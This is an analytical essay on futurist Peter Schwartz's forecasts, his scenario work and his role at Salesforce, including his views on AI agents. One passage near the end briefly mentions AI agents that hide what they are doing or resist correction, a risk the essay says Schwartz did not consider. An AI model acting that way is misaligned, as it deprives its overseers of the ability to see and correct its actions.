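The 1997 article listed ten developments that might cut the boom short, and people now share the list more often than the article. Five of the ten plainly happened. Terrorists attacked the United States in 2001, oil reached a record price in 2008, Russia became a kleptocracy, a pandemic spread around the world in 2020, and voters in several rich countries turned against globalisation.

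Three more happened in part. Relations between America and China deteriorated into what many people call a new cold war, though the two countries still trade heavily. The climate grew warmer, but there was no general breakdown in food supplies. Britain left the European Union, but by then the union had taken in much of Eastern Europe.

The ninth danger was that new technology would fail to raise productivity. Technology advanced quickly, yet productivity growth slowed in many rich countries, including Britain. Only the tenth danger, a surge in cancer caused by pollution, clearly did not happen.

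The list of dangers is impressive, but "The Long Boom" makes little use of it. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, the media scholar Dave Karpf, who assigns the article to his students every semester, points out that it does not discuss how likely the dangers were or what anyone should do about them. He compares the list to a remark, in an 11,000-word description of a picnic, that it might rain.

### Was it a scenario or advocacy?

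Karpf mainly objects that Schwartz and Leyden started from optimism and then looked for trends to support it. He calls such a scenario a prediction with "built-in plausible deniability", because its writers can take credit if it comes true and deny having predicted anything if it doesn't. He also thinks the optimism did harm by encouraging readers to wait for new wealth and ignore who would get it.

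The *Long Boom* article openly aimed to spread "a radically optimistic meme", and the book asked readers to pass the idea on. Both used the language of scenario planning but did not do the job of scenario planning. As a response to Karpf on The Good Men Project notes, *The Long Boom* was a single scenario. By the test in step 7 of Schwartz's own method, a company that relied on it would have been gambling.

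Leyden has defended the work most directly. In a 2022 essay that Karpf quotes at length, he wrote that the main lines of the story had "pretty much played out" by 2020. The number of internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion, China had lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty, and the Dow Jones share index had risen from 5,000 to 30,000. He admitted that the article had been wrong about Mars and too hopeful about the climate. He added that all ten dangers had appeared in some form but had not stopped the larger story.

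The first two figures are strong evidence for part of the original argument. The third is weaker, because Dunn attributes the long rise in share prices after 2009 to the more than $10 trillion that central banks created, rather than to productivity gains from technology. Leyden's last point is the least convincing, because if the boom survived almost everything that "The Long Boom" said could end it, it is hard to see what could have proved the forecast wrong.

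Schwartz gave a more general answer in a 2022 video, which Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* describes. He said that it is almost impossible to get everything right about the future, and that the aim is to test decisions against several scenarios and avoid being wrong in the one that occurs. This is a good defence of *The Art of the Long View*, but not of *The Long Boom*, which gave readers too little to test a decision against.

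He also argued that it is much harder to imagine how things go right than how they go wrong, which is a fair reason to write at least one hopeful scenario. But Schwartz went beyond scenarios and confidently forecast that "the great arc of human progress" would continue despite more wars and pandemics.

*The Transformation*, Leyden's sequel to *The Long Boom*, covers 2020 to 2050. His next book, *The Great Progression*, is due from HarperCollins in January 2027 and argues that AI, clean energy and bioengineering could bring 25 years of rapid progress.

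Leyden has since changed one part of his argument. The 1997 article recommended deregulation and privatisation, but in *A call to innovators in Silicon Valley and beyond*, a talk in San Francisco, he said that new technology would need some government intervention "to make it work for everybody". This partly answers Karpf's complaint about wealth.

Leyden also argues that America reinvents itself about every 80 years, as it did in the Revolution, the Civil War and the Second World War, and that it is doing so again now. The podcaster who calls himself Socrates (2026) objected in *The Great Progression* that each of these earlier reinventions involved bloodshed. He also doubted Leyden's hopes for AI in education, because Denmark and Norway, which put computers in classrooms early, are now taking devices out.

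### *Inevitable Surprises* and the lesser books

Schwartz co-wrote two other books in these years. *When Good Companies Do Bad Things*, which the Long Now Foundation (2010) dates to 1999, dealt with corporate responsibility and the risks of neglecting it. *China's Futures* (2000), with James Ogilvy and Joe Flower, applied scenarios to China's economy, environment and society.

*Inevitable Surprises* (2003) was closer to Wack's search for predetermined elements. Schwartz argued that many coming shocks were already certain, even if their timing was not. He therefore made firmer claims than a scenario planner usually does, and enough time has passed to check several that Adam Smith picked out in his review for Time (2003).

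Schwartz expected China to be the world's second most powerful economy in 2020, and he was right. China overtook Japan to become the second largest in 2010.

Schwartz wrongly expected the American military to leave almost all its overseas bases within five years. In 2008 it still had large garrisons in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and well over 100,000 troops in Iraq.

He also described radical Islamists taking power in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan within ten years, and called the fall of at least one of the three "virtually inevitable". Radical Islamists did not take power in any of them. Egypt came closest when Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood became president in 2012, but he won an election, and the army removed him a year later.

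Other claims were too vague to be much use. Schwartz listed several possible power sources for the car of 2015 and said only that the winner would certainly be green. Smith compared this to a horoscope. The prediction was also wrong, because nearly all cars sold in 2015 ran on petrol or diesel.

Smith made the same complaint about Schwartz's warning that another global plague was inevitable, because Schwartz gave no hint of when or where it would start or what kind of disease it would be. COVID-19 proved him right, but a government could have done little with his warning in 2003. Lock Step got the year and the virus wrong, but it would have been more useful to a planner because it described broken supply chains, empty offices and restrictions that outlasted the disease.

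## What has Schwartz done at Salesforce, and what has Schwartz said about AI there?

Schwartz joined Salesforce in October 2011 as senior vice president for global government relations and strategic planning, little more than a year before GBN stopped being a separate business. Salesforce, based in San Francisco, sells software that companies use to manage their dealings with customers. According to his biography for Singapore International Energy Week, Schwartz directed the company's political and policy work around the world and managed its "ongoing strategic conversation".

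Government relations later dropped out of his title. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes him as senior vice president of strategic planning and says he led the Salesforce Futures LAB, in which the company and its customers discussed provocative ideas about the future. He was chief futures officer by October 2021, when Fortune published his *Salesforce's chief futures officer on how to win in the 'Pandemic Era'*. Salesforce's press biography of February 2023 gives both titles. By early 2024 he was also an adviser to the office of the chief executive, Marc Benioff.

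The team he led, Salesforce Futures, belongs to the company's corporate strategy department. It writes scenarios, publishes a magazine and holds discussions with Salesforce's leaders and customers. The magazine's first issue, in 2024, credited seven people, including Schwartz. Salesforce identified one of them, Mick Costigan, as the team's vice president when it published predictions for 2025.

This work keeps much of GBN's approach. In a 2026 job advertisement for a senior director, Salesforce asked for someone who could define "focal questions", develop original scenarios and build a network of "remarkable thinkers", a phrase close to Wack's "remarkable people". The director would also help establish Salesforce as a leading voice on "the agentic enterprise", meaning a company that relies on AI agents.

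An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as answering questions. Salesforce sells AI agents, so its futures team does marketing as well as planning. Salesforce gives away many of its ideas about the future in the hope of selling software, whereas GBN charged clients for its ideas.

### The COVID-19 scenarios

In 2020 Schwartz worked with Deloitte, the firm that had bought GBN's parent company, on scenarios for the pandemic. In *4 Possible Pandemic Outcomes Every Company Needs to Consider*, Schwartz introduced four scenarios for the world three to five years ahead. They differed mainly in how severe the pandemic became and how well people and countries worked together.

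In "The Passing Storm", governments and health systems brought the disease under control fairly quickly, though small businesses and poorer people suffered lasting harm. In "Good Company", governments struggled and large companies stepped in to help. In "Sunrise in the East", China and its neighbours managed the disease better than Western countries and gained influence as a result. In "Lone Wolves", a long pandemic led countries to close their borders, shorten their supply chains and watch their citizens more closely.

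Deloitte and Salesforce wanted company leaders to consider all four scenarios when planning their next steps. Schwartz recommends testing a particular decision, but this advice was for any company, so each one would have had to supply its own decision to test.

The period the scenarios covered is now over, and none of the four came true in full. The disease took longer to control than "The Passing Storm" projected. Drug companies produced vaccines within a year, as "Good Company" might suggest, but with a lot of government money. Many countries closed their borders, though most later reopened them. China kept deaths low at first, then abruptly abandoned its strict controls in December 2022 after public protests. A company that had prepared for only one of the four scenarios would have missed something important.

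### Six futures for personal AI

At the start of 2024 the team launched a quarterly magazine. The first issue, Salesforce Futures' *Personal AI* (2024), looked ahead to 2027–2029 and was about agents that would work for individuals. The team argued that these agents would spread only if they worked, people wanted them, and somebody could make money from them.

To work well, an agent would need to have information about its user's situation without the user repeating it each time. It would also need to remember past conversations and identify which parts were important or sensitive. Finally, it would have to reason from a goal to a series of steps and carry them out without supervision. The team was least sure about reasoning. Language models in early 2024 had difficulty with complex mathematics and planning, though later models largely overcame these limits.

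The team thought established technology companies had the advantage because they already had the data, the computing power and the devices people carried. It doubted that Humane and Rabbit, two startups selling gadgets with a built-in agent, could match them. It was right about Humane, which stopped selling its device in February 2025 and sold most of its technology to HP.

The team then took three questions and wrote a pair of short futures for each.

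| Question | One future | The other future |
|---|---|---|
| Will personal AI level the playing field or widen the gap? | An influencer with no business training uses AI tools to start a headphone company | The best AI "chiefs of staff" are luxury goods, like "Victor", whose top version costs $100 a month |
| Who pays for it? | Advertisers pay for "Bella", and users put up with sponsored messages | The state provides "AIde", a free assistant for every citizen |
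| Who provides it? | Established companies add agents to their products and take a small share of each transaction | Startups do, and people choose nine or ten specialised AI products |

Mock advertisements and articles illustrated these futures. The sharpest, for AIde, lists reporting "anti-social behavior" among the assistant's uses, next to paying transit fares and applying to university, so that surveillance looks like one more convenience. Each future was followed by questions for businesses, such as whether employees who can afford better AI will be more productive.

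*Personal AI* uses a looser method than *The Art of the Long View*. The team answered each question separately and did not combine the answers, so several of the futures could happen together. For example, one established company could offer most people a free agent with advertisements and offer the rich an expensive one. The team therefore did not have to invent a story for every corner of a matrix, which had caused trouble with Lock Step. But the paper explains little about how the uncertainties affect one another, and it starts from a technology rather than a decision, so it is better for starting a discussion than for testing a plan.

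Schwartz's signed contribution was about privacy. He asked readers to imagine cameras that followed them everywhere, sensors that tracked their emotions and devices that recorded every word they spoke. This was the world of *Minority Report*, one of the films he had advised on. An agent would need much of the same information to be accurate. Schwartz wrote that he knew a few people who would accept that bargain, but "a lot more who wouldn't".

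The point was awkward for a company whose products depend on customer data. The team answered with "the creepy or cool equation", under which sharing data is cool if the user gets enough value in return and creepy if the company seems to get most of the value. This explains how people react but is a poor guide to the risk, because users can be delighted with an agent and still have their data stolen.

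### What Schwartz has said about AI

In 2024, Schwartz discussed consumer agents with Clara Shih, who then ran Salesforce's AI business, in the *Ask More of AI* podcast episode "From 'Minority Report' to Consumer Agents." He said he was optimistic about the future and argued that leaders should design friction into experiences. Friction is anything that slows a customer down, such as an extra step before a purchase, and software companies usually try to remove it.

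Schwartz has also promoted AI for the opposite reason. The description of his webcast *What are the greatest opportunities AI will deliver in our future?* mentions a personal assistant that will "take the friction out of life". The two ideas are compatible if an agent removes friction from chores and leaves it where people ought to stop and think, though a designer would still have to decide which tasks are which.

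His fullest published comments come from Salesforce's annual conference, Dreamforce, in September 2024, where the company launched its agent product, Agentforce. In *The State of AI*, Itai Asseo of Salesforce interviewed Schwartz and Silvio Savarese, the company's chief scientist.

Schwartz said he had taken part in the conversation about AI since about 1972, when he was at SRI, which he called one of America's two centres of AI research, along with MIT. Researchers at the time wanted to understand the brain and then build a model of it, but failed because the brain was harder to understand than they expected. He said AI advanced once researchers stopped depending on a model of the brain.

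That is broadly fair. But neural networks, which Savarese credited with the progress after 2010, began as simplified models of brain cells. Schwartz studied business and society at SRI, so he knew early AI more as a well-placed observer than as a builder.

The heads of a bank and a healthcare company had just told Schwartz how careful they had to be with regulators when Asseo asked him about uncertainty. He answered with two scenarios: rules on personal data might develop quickly and smoothly, or companies' use of AI might decline for a while as some experiments failed. He expected most of the thousands of AI startups to fail and a few to become giants.

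He was more definite about agents, which he said would be everywhere, taking care of things in the background. The key phrase, he said, was "You don't have to think about it". But he said that for "quite some time" people would need to check that agents were doing what humans intended. His example was the scene in *WarGames* in which a scientist realises that the Soviet missiles on the screen are not real.

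These two statements are in tension. In the film, a room full of people is watching the screen when the false attack appears. An agent that works in the background is useful because nobody has to watch it, so nobody may notice its mistake. Savarese partly addressed this by saying that agents should, at critical moments, reveal what they are about to do. Schwartz did not say how people would know when to step in.

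On 28 May 2025 Schwartz gave much the same message to business leaders in Singapore, at an event hosted by the Singapore International Chamber of Commerce (SICC). According to SICC's *2050* (2025), a summary of the event, he acknowledged that AI raised questions about workers losing their jobs, but stressed higher productivity and new opportunities. He also called for responsible innovation, with attention to safety and regulation. He thought the economic case for globalisation was still strong despite political turbulence, a view he had held since *The Long Boom*.

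Two weeks later The Straits Times published an interview with him, Khanna (2025), *2025 could be the year when AI agents take wing, says futurist*. After Schwartz had failed to change a flight in Singapore Airlines' app, the airline's AI agent did it within seconds. He expected 2025 to be a breakout year in which agents would start to transform business, government and society. He said service centres would be the first big use because agents could handle about 80 to 90% of calls. He acknowledged problems from bad actors and geopolitics but was broadly optimistic.

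### The risks he names and the ones he leaves out

Across these statements, Schwartz named loss of privacy, agents' mistakes, job losses, bad actors, political conflict and the failure of many AI companies as risks. At Dreamforce, where he could explain himself most fully, he spoke mainly about mistakes, regulation and business failure. Neither he nor Savarese discussed criminals using agents, a few companies gaining too much power, or people losing control of AI more capable than they are there. Schwartz did say that agents must stay "aligned with human intention", but he treated this as a matter of people catching errors and did not consider agents that hide what they are doing or resist correction.

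His team, Salesforce Futures, discussed the worst fears about AI mainly to argue against them. *Inventing with AI Agents*, which it published in December 2024, blamed films such as *The Terminator* and "AI doomer scenarios" in the press for distorting the debate about jobs. The paper argued that negative scenarios are easier to write than positive ones, and quoted Ogilvy, Schwartz's former partner at GBN, in support.

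Schwartz has made the same argument about pessimism, but that argument does not address how likely the bad scenarios are. The team noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who expect great benefits from AI, also warn of bad outcomes without controls. The team treated these warnings as another source of public fear and did not examine the reasons for them.

The team was more careful about jobs. It admitted that retraining for factory workers in the late twentieth century had often failed and that unemployment had persisted in some areas. It expected workers to adjust more easily to AI, partly because office workers would have less to learn and better tools to learn with. It also cited a study led by the economist David Autor, which found that 60% of the jobs Americans held in 2018 had not existed in 1940. This is encouraging about the long run, but those jobs appeared over 78 years, and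 workers who lose their jobs need new ones much sooner.

In the same issue, Schwartz's team called Agentforce, which Salesforce had just put on sale, "an incredible breakthrough" and said the team would now move from imagining the future to shaping it. At Dreamforce, Schwartz advised business leaders to build an agent and experiment, which was sensible and was also what Salesforce wanted its customers to do. Salesforce's commercial interest doesn't make his views insincere, since he was an optimist about technology long before he joined the company.

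### How agents have spread since

Customer service has gone roughly as Schwartz expected. By May 2026 agents were resolving nearly 74% of Salesforce's own support cases without human help, according to ATxSG's *Are You The Last Leader To Manage Humans Alone?*, the programme note for a talk by Schwartz at a Singapore technology summit. That is a little below his 80 to 90%, but his figure described what agents could do. The example is also a favourable one, because Salesforce has an interest in making its own agents look good.

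Schwartz's wider claim about 2025 was premature, though others went further. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (January 2026) looked back at OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that fully autonomous AIs would join the workforce in 2025, which had not happened. Schwartz had said only that agents would begin to transform business and society. That claim is easier to defend, but it is also harder to check.

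Knight (2026) reports in *AI agents at Dreamforce 2026* that by September 2026 the conversation at Dreamforce had moved from demonstrations to measurable results. Companies that install Salesforce's software were still considering how to charge for AI. One of them, OSF Digital, reported demand for help finding the uses most likely to pay off, according to *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026). Salesforce's customers had clearly adopted agents by then, but many were still working out where they were worth the money.

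Schwartz also said at Dreamforce in 2024 that "we're going to a world where agents talk to agents". More than two years later, *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Savarese co-wrote, examined how agents persuade and negotiate with each other. It opens with a shopper whose assistant looks for a car under $35,000 by talking to the sales agents of three dealerships. The scene is set in "the near future", so Schwartz's forecast had not yet come true in December 2026, at least for buying a car.

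### Outside posts and current position

Since 2022, Schwartz has chaired the board of the B612 Foundation, which works to protect the Earth from asteroids. His Energy Week biography also lists him as a board member of the Center for a New American Security, which studies defence and foreign policy. It lists him as a member of Singapore's Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council and a board member of the country's Centre for Strategic Futures. Singapore's government had been a GBN client.

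The latest dated evidence of his position at Salesforce is from May 2026, when the Singapore summit's programme listed him as the company's chief futures officer. He was 79. The 2026 job advertisement says the futures team works "in the tradition Peter Schwartz helped establish", which sounds like a tribute to a founder, but it does not say he has left.
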